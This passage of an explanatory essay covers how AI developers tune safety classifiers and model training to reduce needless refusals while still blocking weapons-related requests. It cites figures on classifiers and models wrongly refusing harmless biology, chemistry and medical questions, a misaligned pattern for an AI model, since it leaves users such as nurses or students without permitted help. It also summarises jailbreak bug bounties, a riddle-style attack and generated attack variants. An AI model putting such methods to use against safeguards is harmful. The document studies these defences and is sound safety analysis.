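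Blocks across a whole subject barely show up in an overall average, such as Anthropic's launch figure of under 5 percent of sessions. The outside test put 120 harmless exam questions to Fable 5 through Claude Code, and the classifier blocked 43 of them:

| Subject | Blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
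| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| Maths, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions. School biology fared worse than virology, a result the test's write-up emphasizes, but the difference is only four questions and could be chance. The test was also run at only one point in time, and Anthropic can change the classifier without changing the model.

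Anthropic defends the broad blocks mainly on the grounds that the alternative was delaying the model for everyone by "weeks or months". According to the system card, the company put robustness and coverage first in order to launch sooner, and left precision for later. Hardly any users are worse off than they would have been with a delay. A biologist gets answers from Opus 4.8 either way, while a programmer gets Fable 5 two months earlier. The exceptions are people whose software didn't switch models automatically. In the outside test, a blocked question produced an error message, so a student would have been better off staying with Opus. The estimated delay was realistic, since the retrained biology classifier, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85 percent, arrived on August 7, about eight weeks after the launch.

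But this comparison includes only users' gains and losses. A delay would also have prevented any harmful answers that got past the new classifiers in those weeks, and the victims of a biological attack would mostly not be Anthropic's customers. The case for launching therefore depends on the classifiers catching nearly all harmful requests from determined attackers, which is harder to establish than a low rate of fallbacks. Anthropic had doubled its safeguards staff in the month before the launch, and outside testers had made progress towards a universal jailbreak but had not found one. The company also had a commercial interest in launching. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* points out that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards good enough to release such a model to the public.

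If Anthropic was going to launch in June, the broad block on biology was a reasonable choice. But the small downside of fallbacks doesn't show whether Anthropic should have launched then.

### What the cost rule leaves uncertain

The example treats a wrongful block as a small nuisance, but it may be far worse for a doctor with a patient waiting or a security engineer with a server under attack. In cybersecurity, wrongful blocks can even help attackers, because flaws that defenders don't find stay open. Anthropic argues that finding and responsibly disclosing flaws helps defenders more than attackers. Suppose that, once the company counts this lost work, a miss is only 1,000 times as harmful as a wrongful block. Of the three thresholds, 0.9 then leads to the least total harm, and wrongful blocks fall from 50,000 to 5,000 a day. A single threshold that is right for people asking out of curiosity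 will be too strict for the doctor.

The costs are also guesses. If a wrongful block wastes $5 of someone's time, a miss that is 10,000 times as costly must cost $50,000 on average. If the harm in question is a catastrophe that does $100 billion of damage, that average assumes one missed request in 2 million leads to it. If the true rate is one in 20 million, the ratio drops to 1,000 and the company should use the loosest threshold. If it is one in 200,000, the company should use the strictest. Nobody has the data to tell which of these rates is right.

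A company can still avoid some bad choices without an exact figure. In the example, 0.7 is the best of the three thresholds whenever a miss is between 3,000 and 25,000 times as bad as a wrongful block. Anyone who chooses 0.7 is in effect assuming that the true ratio lies in that range, and others can dispute that assumption if they know about it. But the range depends on how many harmful requests there are, which is also uncertain because the company can't count the ones it missed. With 10 harmful requests a day instead of 100, the range would be 30,000 to 250,000. None of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta appears to have published the weights it gives to misses and wrongful blocks when setting its thresholds.

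Attackers may also get the same help from a less guarded model, in which case failing to block them does almost no extra harm. This objection is especially strong for the safety margin in cybersecurity, where Anthropic blocks many searches for flaws that other tools can already find. Anthropic would presumably reply that it blocks these searches to catch more dangerous ones that resemble them, but that is a good reason only if the classifier can't tell the two apart.

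Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse provides a little evidence about what attackers use. The operations it describes involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. None involved Fable or a Mythos-class model, apart from one attempt to copy Claude's abilities into another model. This is consistent with a wide margin driving attackers to easier tools. But the public could use Fable 5 for only about two months of the period the report covers, and the report is a selection of notable cases that Anthropic caught.

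### Moving along the curve and improving it

Changing only the threshold moves a company along the existing curve, while improving the classifier gives it a better curve. In the example, cutting the false-positive rate from 0.5 to 0.05 percent while keeping recall at 95 percent reduces the total daily loss from 100,000 units to 55,000, which is lower than any threshold on the old curve can achieve.

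Published results often make it hard to tell which of these has happened. In SecureBio's test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refused more of both the harmful and the harmless requests than its predecessor did. Either the same safeguards at a stricter setting or better safeguards at a stricter setting could produce this pattern. The clearest way to find out is to hold one error rate fixed and compare the other, which is why Cunningham and colleagues set their classifiers to the same refusal rate before comparing them.

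The final system works in two stages. A linear probe that takes little compute checks all traffic and passes about 5.5 percent of it to a larger classifier. The system then combines the two scores, which helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. A false alarm from the probe only leads to a second check, so the probe can be oversensitive without refusing anyone. Out of 10 million requests, about 550,000 would get the second check and 5,000 would be refused.

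The larger classifier also reads each answer together with the request. In one example from the paper, a riddle leads the model to describe how to make hydrochloric acid as a marriage of "sun's fire" and "sea's gift". The answer looks innocent by itself, but much less innocent when read with the riddle's clues.

The new system refused 0.050 percent of real traffic, down from 0.073 percent for the previous generation. Attackers also found fewer serious weaknesses, meaning attacks that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. They found one in about 198,000 attempts on the new system (0.005 per thousand) and 13 in 695,000 on the old one (0.019 per thousand). Both error rates should fall if the trade-off curve has improved, and both did.

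The fall in refusals is well supported, but finding one weakness is compatible with a long-run rate of up to 0.028 per thousand, which is worse than the old system's measured rate. A second experiment gives firmer evidence. It tested the classifiers on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from people trying to get dangerous information, with each classifier set to refuse 0.1 percent of WildChat. The probe and the larger classifier together let fewer attacks through than either did alone. But recorded attacks don't adapt to a new defence, so the experiment doesn't show how well the system would withstand attackers who change their methods.

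A company can also reduce its blocks by changing the policy. After Anthropic decided to allow searches for flaws in source code on Fable 5.1, it measured fewer blocks on them. Because the rules had changed, this drop is weak evidence that the classifier had become better at telling attackers from defenders. Blocks on defensive coding are a better measure, since the policy was always meant to allow it. Those blocks also fell, while the classifiers still caught essentially everything in Anthropic's test of harmful requests. That looks like a real improvement, although a test this easy for the classifiers can't reveal a small loss of recall on harder cases.

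A more capable model makes each miss more dangerous, so the company may use part of a classifier's improvement to catch more harmful requests instead of blocking fewer harmless ones. Fable 5.1's wider safety margin is an example.

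## Retraining the classifier

Companies usually improve a classifier by retraining it, but staff should first check that the classifier made the mistake. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a bug bounty at Anthropic in which one tester seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. Retraining would not have fixed the problem, because the classifier had flagged the harmful text correctly. A fault elsewhere in the system had let up to 128 more tokens (short pieces of text) through to the tester.

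The same paper introduced the method behind Anthropic's current biology classifier. Staff write down what the classifier should block and allow, and a language model turns those rules into training examples.

### From written rules to training examples

The written rules form the classifier's constitution. In the 2025 version for chemical weapons, the blocked categories include obtaining or producing the most tightly restricted chemicals and turning them into weapons. The allowed categories include common medicines, school chemistry and the chemistry of cooking. The allowed list also includes crimes unrelated to chemistry, such as making a fake ID, because this classifier is meant only to stop chemical weapons.

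If complaints show that a classifier keeps blocking nurses who ask about overdoses, staff could add an allowed category, "assessing and treating a suspected overdose of a common medicine", and a blocked one, "choosing a dose to poison someone unnoticed". A language model then writes many questions and answers for each category. Sharma and colleagues used a model trained only to be helpful, since an ordinary one would refuse to write the harmful examples. A further check removes any remaining refusals, because labelling them as harmful answers would teach the classifier to treat harmless text as harmful.

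The next step is augmentation, which makes the examples more varied without changing their meaning. Programs translate them, paraphrase them, change the system prompt, or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. When a researcher reports a new jailbreak, staff can add its style to those the programs use. They should apply it to harmless examples as well as harmful ones, so that the classifier doesn't learn to treat the style itself as a sign of harm.

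The 2025 system trained two classifiers on this material. One checks the user's request. The other checks the answer as the model writes it, estimates after every token whether the whole answer will be harmful, and stops the text once the score passes a threshold. Both start from a base model, which has learned to predict text but has had no safety training. Starting from a safety-trained model gave worse results, probably because its earlier training already gave it criteria for harm, which may, for example, lead it to treat any discussion of explosives as dangerous.

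Developers also need harmless training text that isn't derived from the rules. Anthropic had contractors supply a pool of it. To set the thresholds, the researchers looked for the combination that caught the most jailbreaks while adding at most 0.5 percentage points of refusals on longer WildChat conversations and at most 5 points on OR-Bench's harmless but suspicious-looking prompts.

With this method, staff can use a complaint to retrain the classifier without training it on the user's conversation. They take only a category from the nurse's report, and a model invents example questions, but these may not resemble what nurses really type. Cunningham and colleagues, who built the successor to this system, suggest that training data closer to real traffic could produce better classifiers.

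Adding allowed categories also helps the classifier catch more harm. In one experiment, including the examples made from them improved the classifiers' resistance to jailbreaks by over 40 percent. This happens because when harmless questions get lower scores, the company can lower the threshold and catch more harmful requests without blocking more harmless ones. Early experiments also tested the process that matters most for user feedback, which is adding allowed categories that an earlier version tended to refuse and then retraining the classifier. This reduced false positives, though the paper gives no figure.

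### The first results

In about two months, 183 active testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to jailbreak the prototype, and none found a jailbreak that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. But the prototype refused about 44 percent of traffic on claude.ai, which made it unusable in a real product.

For the next version, the researchers greatly expanded the list of allowed categories, added training data and reset the thresholds. They tested it on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts about chemical weapons. The classifiers cut the share of prompts that succeeded from 86 percent to 4.4 percent, according to Anthropic's announcement of the method. The refusal rate for ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, which was not statistically significant. Computing costs rose by 23.7 percent.

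A public challenge in February 2025 gave people a week to attack a similar system. The system held for five days, and then four participants got it to answer all eight of the challenge's questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged throughout, so attackers could keep working against the same version, whereas a company monitoring real traffic would update its classifiers.

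The small average rise in refusals hid a steep increase for people whose work lies close to the blocked subject. Sharma and colleagues ran the same classifiers on several kinds of harmless text:

| Harmless text | Blocked by the classifiers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary claude.ai conversations | 0.38% |
| Chemistry questions from MMLU, a general exam-style test | 1.5% |
| Users' chemistry conversations from WildChat | 3.4% |
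| Chemistry questions from GPQA, a graduate-level test | 26% |

The first and third figures count only the refusals that the classifiers added to the model's own. A chemist asking graduate-level questions could therefore expect roughly 70 times as many wrongful blocks as the average user. The researchers attribute this to the classifiers' limited understanding of technical material. Larger classifiers generally blocked fewer harmless chemistry questions while resisting attacks equally well, which supports that explanation, but they cost more to run.

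### Screening in two stages

Further attacks on the 2025 system showed the danger of judging requests and answers separately. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with one that reads both together, which increased the compute needed for the safeguards by half. To offset this, they added a check that runs before it and uses less compute.

Suppose the larger classifier uses 1 unit of compute for each request it processes. In the first two-stage version, a smaller classifier that used about a third as much processed every request and passed about 10 percent to the larger one. The average was therefore 0.33 + 0.10, or 0.43 units per request, most of it for the first stage. The final version replaces the smaller classifier with a linear probe, which uses almost no compute and passes on about 5.5 percent, so the average falls to about 0.055 units. That is about an eighth of 0.43,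 which matches the saving reported in the paper.

The probe needs little computation because it reuses internal numbers that the guarded model already produces. The model computes thousands of these numbers in every layer as it processes each token. The probe multiplies each one by a weight learned in training and adds up the results. For one open model from Google, this takes an estimated 377,000 operations per token, while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

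Two details of the probe's training reduce false alarms. Training averages the probe's score over 16 tokens, so that one odd word can't trigger it. It also puts most weight on the places where the harm score is highest. Without this weighting, the probe would learn to give high scores to any opening that harmful and harmless texts share, such as "How much of this painkiller is dangerous for an adult".

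In principle, a second stage can also reduce wrongful blocks, because the system blocks a harmless request only if both stages flag it. Suppose the larger classifier alone would wrongly block 10,000 of 10 million harmless requests. If the probe clears 6,000 of those 10,000, then 4,000 wrongful blocks remain. But harmful requests that the probe clears never reach the larger classifier. If the probe flags 98 of 100 harmful requests and the larger classifier catches 95 percent of those 98, the system blocks about 93, whereas the larger classifier alone would block 95.

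The four systems that Cunningham and colleagues compared give a less tidy picture:

| System | Computing cost (oldest = 100) | Real traffic refused | Serious weaknesses per million attack attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One classifier that reads both | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
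| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

Reading requests and answers together nearly halved refusals. Adding a first stage hardly changed them, and switching to the probe increased them somewhat. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often, which may partly explain the increase. So the second stage mainly saved money, which made the more accurate classifier affordable. The final system adds only about 1 percent to the cost of running the model. The figures in the last column are based on very few discoveries, and skilled testers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system.

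Anthropic says in its summary that refusals fell by 87 percent, from 0.38 to 0.05 percent. This exaggerates the new design's effect, because the older figure comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations and the newer one from a month of individual requests. In the paper's own comparison, refusals fell by just under a third.

All of these tests concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic also runs linear probes on cybersecurity traffic, and OpenAI's two-stage screening covers cybersecurity too. The error rates may not apply there, because much legitimate security work looks just like an attack, while ordinary conversation rarely resembles weapons research.

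### Responding to one new jailbreak

A redesign takes months, and a company that has just received a jailbreak report needs a faster fix. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested whether a filter could learn to block a whole family of jailbreaks from a single example. For each of six published families, they gave a language model a successful attack and asked it to write about 1,000 similar ones aimed at other harmful requests. They then used these variants and harmless conversations from WildChat to retrain a filter that reads users' requests.

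Retrained on one example from each family, the filter cut the success rate of new attacks from the same families by 99.6 percent on average. The researchers also altered the attacks, as someone might once the originals stopped working. The success rate of these altered attacks fell by 93.6 percent. They still belonged to the same six families, however, so the result is little evidence of how the filter would handle a jailbreak built on a new idea.

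Much of the improvement came from the variants. When the researchers retrained the filter on the original examples alone, about 12 percent of attacks succeeded across both test sets, compared with about 1.3 percent when they used all the variants. In a simpler method, a language model wrote text patterns to match the attacks. This method blocked the reported families of attacks well, but it lost much more of its effectiveness than the retrained filter did when the attacks changed.

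Refusals of harmless conversations rose only slightly with the retrained filter. This result calls for some caution because the harmless conversations used for training and testing both came from WildChat, and the researchers suspect that the filter had partly adapted to that dataset.

By May 2025, Anthropic had made rapid response part of its plan to guard against biological and chemical weapons. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) says that the company can often adjust a classifier within one to ten days, but that a basic flaw revealed by an attack may take weeks or months to fix. When choosing a response, staff consider how widely known the jailbreak is, how well it works, what each option would cost and how it would affect legitimate users. The bounty and other testing had found a few potentially effective jailbreaks, and the company said it had effective fixes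 for all of them.

Ten days can be fast enough if attackers need the model's help for much longer. Anthropic expected that someone without expert training would need answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months to develop such a weapon. In the public challenge, the four people who answered every question needed an estimated 50 hours on average to get past the safeguards. An attacker whose jailbreak stops working after a week may have to spend those hours again to find another.

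This reasoning fails when a single answer can cause the harm. Peng and colleagues warn against relying on rapid response alone in such cases, and Anthropic concedes that it has less protection against threats that require only a little guidance. In cybersecurity, an attacker may need just one working exploit, and will still have it after a patch arrives on the tenth day.

### The August 2026 biology update

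Anthropic's largest published correction loosened the broad block on biology that Fable 5 had at launch. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the block had become a running joke among users. Some users also complained that harmless requests had stopped their sessions partway through a task.

Over several weeks, Anthropic staff rewrote the rules in the biology classifier's constitution and described harmless uses in detail. They asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on the changes, but Anthropic doesn't name the experts or say what their comments changed. Staff then generated new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that it would "still generally trigger" on harmful requests and on dual-use research.

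In Anthropic's tests, the update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85 percent across its products. That figure includes all such fallbacks, not just mistaken ones, so it doesn't measure the fall in errors. People who ask what a lab result means, what might be causing a symptom or how something in biology works should now get an answer from Fable 5 far more often. Doctors and nurses can use it for more of their clinical work.

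Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, which by August was Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledges that this leaves Fable 5 unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development. Anthropic also kept a safety margin. After the update, one observer joked that Fable 5 still refused to answer basic questions about human reproduction.

Rewriting the rules was the sensible way to fix a problem this broad. Lowering every biology score would have let through people trying to make toxins as well as students, whereas a detailed list of harmless uses gives the classifier something to learn from. Anthropic credits the result partly to the classifier getting better at telling harmless questions from dual-use ones. But the company published no figures for how many harmful requests the classifier caught before and after the change, so outsiders can't tell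 how much of the 85 percent came from greater accuracy and how much from allowing more requests.

It is also unclear how much user reports contributed in cybersecurity, where Anthropic reported 60 percent fewer false positives with Fable 5.1, partly because of the new rule on vulnerability searches. The announcement of the biology update mentions experts but doesn't explain how the company used individual complaints. Users had clearly drawn attention to the problem, but it is unknown how much their reports shaped the new categories.

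### How one fix causes the next error

A patch for one jailbreak easily blocks harmless requests that resemble it. The classifier that Anthropic trained after the Amazon report, for example, interrupts routine debugging. A thousand variants of the same attack may share a subject, format and tone, and a classifier can learn to treat any of these as a sign of danger. If the reported jailbreak was presented as a hospital case, the retrained classifier may start to block real hospital cases. A test on ordinary conversations would probably miss this, because few of them involve hospital cases. Staff therefore also need to test the classifier on harmless prompts written in the attack's style.

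Sometimes a company overblocks on purpose because the exact rule would be too hard to apply. The 2025 request classifier had instructions to flag every conversation in which someone tried to teach the model a cipher or a new language, whatever the content. That rule is easy to follow and leaves little room for dispute, but it also flags conversations with a novelist who has invented a language or a pupil who has homework on codes.

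Adding an exception to fix one complaint creates the opposite problem. Once the classifier allows questions about treating overdoses, a poisoner has a reason to pose as a nurse. Whether the exception is still worthwhile depends on how many people do this. If a miss is again 10,000 times as bad as a wrongful block, the exception must allow more than 10,000 additional harmless requests for each additional harmful one. Suppose it allows 30,000 more harmless requests a day and two more harmful ones. Measured in wrongful blocks, the benefit is 30,000 and the harm is 20,000. If word gets around over the next month and the two become four, the harm rises to 40,000, and the company should narrow the exception again, even if it passed every test at launch.

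Wording the blocked categories narrowly helps. A nurse needs to know whether the patient is in danger and what to do next, but not which drug is hardest to detect afterwards. The finer the distinction, though, the harder it is to produce clean training data. Sharma and colleagues left automatically generated attacks out of the training data for their chemical-weapons classifiers because the supposedly harmless examples that came with them were too similar to the blocked categories and interfered with training. Complaints tend to involve these borderline cases. For such cases, a company probably has to pay experts to label examples by hand or run a larger classifier that can learn the difference.

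Retraining can also undo earlier repairs, so Sharma and colleagues recommend checking whether a new version has become weak against a known type of attack. Each new version also needs testing on requests that users complained were wrongly blocked, or it may block the nurse's question again.

Fast patching adds to the risk of overblocking. Anthropic can often patch a jailbreak within ten days, but the biology carve-outs came about eight weeks after launch. If Anthropic releases several patches for every rewrite of the allowed categories, the classifier may grow steadily stricter between rewrites, even if each patch seemed reasonable when approved.

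## Training the model to refuse less and answer safely

When the model itself refuses the nurse's question about a painkiller overdose, the developer has to change the model's safety training, because retraining a classifier won't help. Safety training usually pairs harmful requests with refusals and ordinary requests with answers. The model learns to refuse based on whatever went with refusals in these examples, which includes harmful purposes but also alarming words, whole topics and even common phrases. If "overdose" appears almost only in requests paired with refusals, the model is unlikely to learn that a nurse may need an answer.

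### How harmless wording leads to refusals

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, call such harmless cues refusal triggers. In one of their examples, a user asks for help making a fake testimonial video in which actors pose as real customers. The model also learns to associate refusal with the harmless parts of the request, which are asking for help and making a video.

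To test this, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite harmful training requests to keep only the harmless parts. For example, a request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one about opening the cabinet legally. The researchers then gave safety training to a version of Meta's Llama 3 that rarely refuses. Before this training, the model refused 3.6 percent of the rewritten requests. After training on only harmful requests and refusals, it refused all of them. When the training also included ordinary requests with answers, it still refused 71 percent. The model refused less when GPT-4o moved further from the original wording, but it still refused 45 percent of the most heavily altered requests.

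The wording of the refusals matters as well. A typical refusal in training data has a stock opening, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", followed by reasons. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, trained small models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples. Some versions learned from complete refusals and others from the reasons alone. The researchers then tested them on two sets of harmless prompts that look alarming (XSTest and OKTest) and two sets of harmful ones (AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct):

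| Model | Refusals used in training | XSTest answered | OKTest answered | AdvBench answered | MaliciousInstruct answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Opening and reasons | 39% | 41% | 2% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reasons only | 71% | 60% | 2% | 6% |
| Mistral-7B | Opening and reasons | 49% | 55% | 1% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | Reasons only | 75% | 77% | 4% | 6% |

Without the stock opening, both models answered far more harmless prompts and slightly more harmful ones. The versions with and without it did about equally well on four sets of jailbreak-style prompts. Reasons that named the requested action worked better than general ones. Llama answered 80 percent of XSTest's harmless prompts with "counterfeiting money is illegal" and 66 percent with "this kind of behavior is illegal", though the specific reason also led it to answer slightly more of the harmful prompts.

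A language model writes one piece of text at a time, so if every refusal starts the same way, the model in effect decides whether to refuse before it writes anything. Kim and Kim examined which words in 79 harmless prompts most influenced how Llama's answer began. After training with stock openings, the most influential word was an alarming one in 48 prompts and an uninformative one in 24. After training on reasons alone, the strongest influence was a meaningful part of the question in 78 prompts.

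Repeating the same opening seems to cause much of the problem, even when the opening isn't a refusal. When all the reasons began with "Thank you for asking!", Llama answered only 44 percent of XSTest's harmless prompts. With 15 differently worded refusals as openings, it answered 55 percent, still well below the 71 percent it answered with no opening.

In another experiment, the researchers used the stock opening only for harmful requests that contained one chosen word. When the word was "shoot", the share of harmless "shoot" questions that Llama answered fell from 88 to 72 percent, a drop of eight questions out of 50. For "kill", the difference was only three questions. The effect wasn't limited to the chosen word, since the share of harmless questions about money that Llama answered fell from 60 to 42 percent even when the chosen word was a different one.

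Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, measured the repetition directly. In the most repetitive of three safety datasets, only 4.8 percent of the two-word sequences in the responses were distinct, compared with 20.5 percent in ordinary answers. They also trained versions of the small model Llama-3.2-1B on different shares of safety data. The reported rate of false refusals on XSTest rose from 63 percent with no safety data to 84 percent with 40 percent safety data and 97 percent with only safety data. The 63 percent rate is oddly high for a model that has seen no safety examples, and the paper doesn't define the measure clearly, so the upward trend is more informative than the individual figures.

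Liu and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the model. They compared the models' internal activations using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data varies most. As the share of safety data grew, one of the main directions moved further from its position in the model trained without safety data. They added a term to the training objective to make these patterns more stable. The model's score for answering harmless XSTest prompts rose from 0.51 to 0.86, and its score on a test of harmful requests rose from 0.74 to 0.84.

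Both errors therefore became less common, but the reason is unclear. According to the paper's summary, the new term penalises models whose activations vary mostly in a few directions, but the published formula rewards them. Another developer would have to find out which version produced the result before using the method.

### Adding harmless examples that look risky

Refusal triggers suggest a simple remedy: pair the same words and topics with full answers. Xue and colleagues turned their harmless rewrites into 248 training examples and compared them with about 22,000 general ones from a public dataset called Alpaca. These are the unweighted averages over five tests with harmless requests and three with harmful ones:

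| Model | Harmless examples used in training | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Before safety training | 6.5% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3 | About 22,000 general | 89.6% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3 | 248 matched | 28.5% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5 | Before safety training | 3.9% | 85.5% |
| Qwen2.5 | About 22,000 general | 67.5% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5 | 248 matched | 28.5% | 3.2% |

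The matched examples prevented most of the needless refusals, but both models also let through roughly ten times as many harmful requests as when trained on general examples. The researchers say their method brought refusals below their original level, but these figures contradict that. The comparison also overstates the method's benefit, because the Llama model trained on general examples refused 96 percent of school maths problems, and no company would release such a model. The researchers also identified refusals by stock phrases, so an answer that declined in other words counted as a successful attack.

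How closely the harmless examples resemble the harmful ones affects the balance between refusing harmless requests and answering harmful ones. When Xue and colleagues used looser rewrites, Llama refused between 55 and 60 percent of everyday requests, up from 21 percent, and answered about 4 percent of harmful requests in one test, down from 8 percent.

Since a small number of examples may be enough, a company could build a training set from the complaints it receives. It could collect a few hundred blocked questions about overdoses, have experts write full answers, and train the model on them alongside refusals of requests for help poisoning someone. Unlike a general dataset, the complaints would show which words and topics still trigger refusals.

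### Reasoning about purpose before answering

Even with more examples, the model must infer which differences matter. A developer can also train it to consider the request and the safety policy before it answers. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) summarises how OpenAI did this for its reasoning models o1 and o3, using a method it calls deliberative alignment. OpenAI adds the relevant policy to a prompt, tells a model to consult it, and records the model's reasoning and answer. Another model, also given the policy, removes examples with unsafe answers. OpenAI then trains the model on the remaining examples with the policy taken out of the prompts, so that it learns to recall the rules. Further training rewards it for applying them correctly.

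Reasoning doesn't always make a model safer, though. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models* that open models from DeepSeek resisted harmful requests much better with their reasoning switched off. A model that has learned to reason only about solving problems may use that reasoning to fulfill a harmful request.

To fix this, they have the model decide whether to refuse before it starts reasoning. They train a small classifier to copy the decisions of a safer model, which can be the reasoning model itself with reasoning turned off. During training, the reasoning model also has to predict these decisions from its internal activations before it writes any reasoning. On six open models, this cut the success rate of one automated jailbreak method from 44–69 percent to at most 3.7 percent. But if the safer model needlessly refuses the nurse, the reasoning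 model learns to do the same.

The amount of reasoning can also vary between users. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) describes a slider that lets paying ChatGPT users choose how much effort the model puts into a response. A developer should therefore test for both errors at several settings, since a model may recognise the nurse's purpose only when it reasons at length.

### One question, three answers

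Even a model that reasons well can't always tell what someone wants. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of a question about the current, battery and wiring needed to set off a small pyrotechnic charge from 25 metres away. The person asking may be preparing a fireworks display, working on a school project or building a bomb.

OpenAI's o3 gave full instructions, with calculations and recommended parts, which would have helped a bomb maker as much as a display technician. When Yuan and colleagues asked for the same information in slightly more suspicious wording, o3 replied only that it couldn't help. That refusal would have given nothing to a technician who happened to use that wording, and a bomb maker could have got around it by rephrasing the question.

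GPT-5, whose training used the newer method, withheld the specifications and explained why. It told the user to work under a licensed pyrotechnician, consult the safety standards and get the manufacturer's data sheet. It also offered to write a list of questions for the supplier and a circuit template without numbers. OpenAI calls this type of answer a safe completion. o3's full answer would still have been more useful to a technician who already has the data sheet.

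### How safe completions work

Yuan and colleagues first train the model to choose between a direct answer, a safe completion with general guidance, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and learns from their scores, then refines the choice. One grading model scores each answer's safety from 0 to 1, and severe violations get 0. Another scores its helpfulness from 0 to 1. Useful alternatives can earn a high helpfulness score even if the answer doesn't do what the user asked. The reward is:

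*reward* = *helpfulness* × *safety*

With invented scores, the fireworks question might work out like this:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flat refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| General guidance and alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

If training rewarded only the correct choice between answering and refusing, one of the first two answers would count as right, depending on how OpenAI had labelled the prompt. Multiplying the scores makes both of them poor choices.

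OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illegal activity. The old version had the model refuse requests for advice on wrongdoing and requests that closely resembled them. The new version prohibits "meaningful facilitation", meaning answers that would make a harmful act materially easier. For example, the model may now give a broad overview of how car thieves work, but not detailed instructions. If a user says they want to hurt someone, the model should refuse to give even general information that it could give to other users.

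### What the experiment found

Yuan and colleagues compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking and trained two smaller models that differed only in their safety training. They generated four answers to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT and had a reasoning model grade the answers.

In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training made answers to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same on clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones. Unsafe answers increased slightly on malicious prompts about illegal activity. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 throughout, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones, but the two models also differed in design, data and general ability.

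Unsafe answers also became less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 14.7 percent of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7 percent of o3's.

Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy compared two models' answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity. They rated 90 percent of the controlled safe-completion model's answers as safe, against 87 percent of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53 percent of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30 percent. This supports the automated grades, since the reviewers reached similar conclusions without the policy.

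The experiment provides less evidence about needless refusals than these results suggest. In the controlled pair, helpfulness rose most on malicious prompts, by more than one point on a four-point scale. A flat refusal automatically got the lowest score, so adding an explanation and alternatives raised the score. The gain on harmless prompts was statistically significant but small. The researchers also averaged helpfulness only over safe answers, which excludes cases where a refusal-trained model complied fully, as o3 did with the fireworks question. The method's clearest benefit is therefore in ambiguous cases, not on obviously harmless questions.

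### What OpenAI has published since

In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI called its main safety measure "not_unsafe". For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports a "safe completion rate" instead. This rate measures only whether the model's words and actions comply with the policy, so a flat refusal would still pass, even though the name suggests that the answer must be useful. OpenAI therefore measures over-refusal separately, and reports that Astra also adds fewer needless or judgmental caveats than earlier models.

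OpenAI now applies the idea to agents, whose actions can do harm even if their final message is harmless. It also tests models on conversations about self-harm and violence in which the user's purpose can be inferred only from the conversation as a whole.

In cybersecurity, OpenAI still relies heavily on refusals. Astra refuses 91.5 percent of the requests in OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web (2026) reports that Astra also refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits, which show that an attack works. A safe partial answer is hard to imagine in such cases, because an exploit without its crucial step is no use to a defender either.

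*ALTSTEER (2026)* adjusts the model's internal activations so that refusals include explanations and alternatives, without changing which requests the model refuses. This would make correct refusals more useful, but if the model wrongly refused a nurse's question about a dose, the nurse would still not get an answer.

### When partial answers are unsafe or too vague

Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested in *OpenSafeIntent* whether 20 models adjust their help to the user's purpose. They wrote harmless, ambiguous and malicious versions of 115 tasks, plus four rewordings of each ambiguous prompt. On the ambiguous prompts, 58 percent of general answers about the risky topic were unsafe, compared with 52 percent of direct answers. When models turned the request into a safer task and gave concrete help with that, 19 percent of their answers were unsafe.

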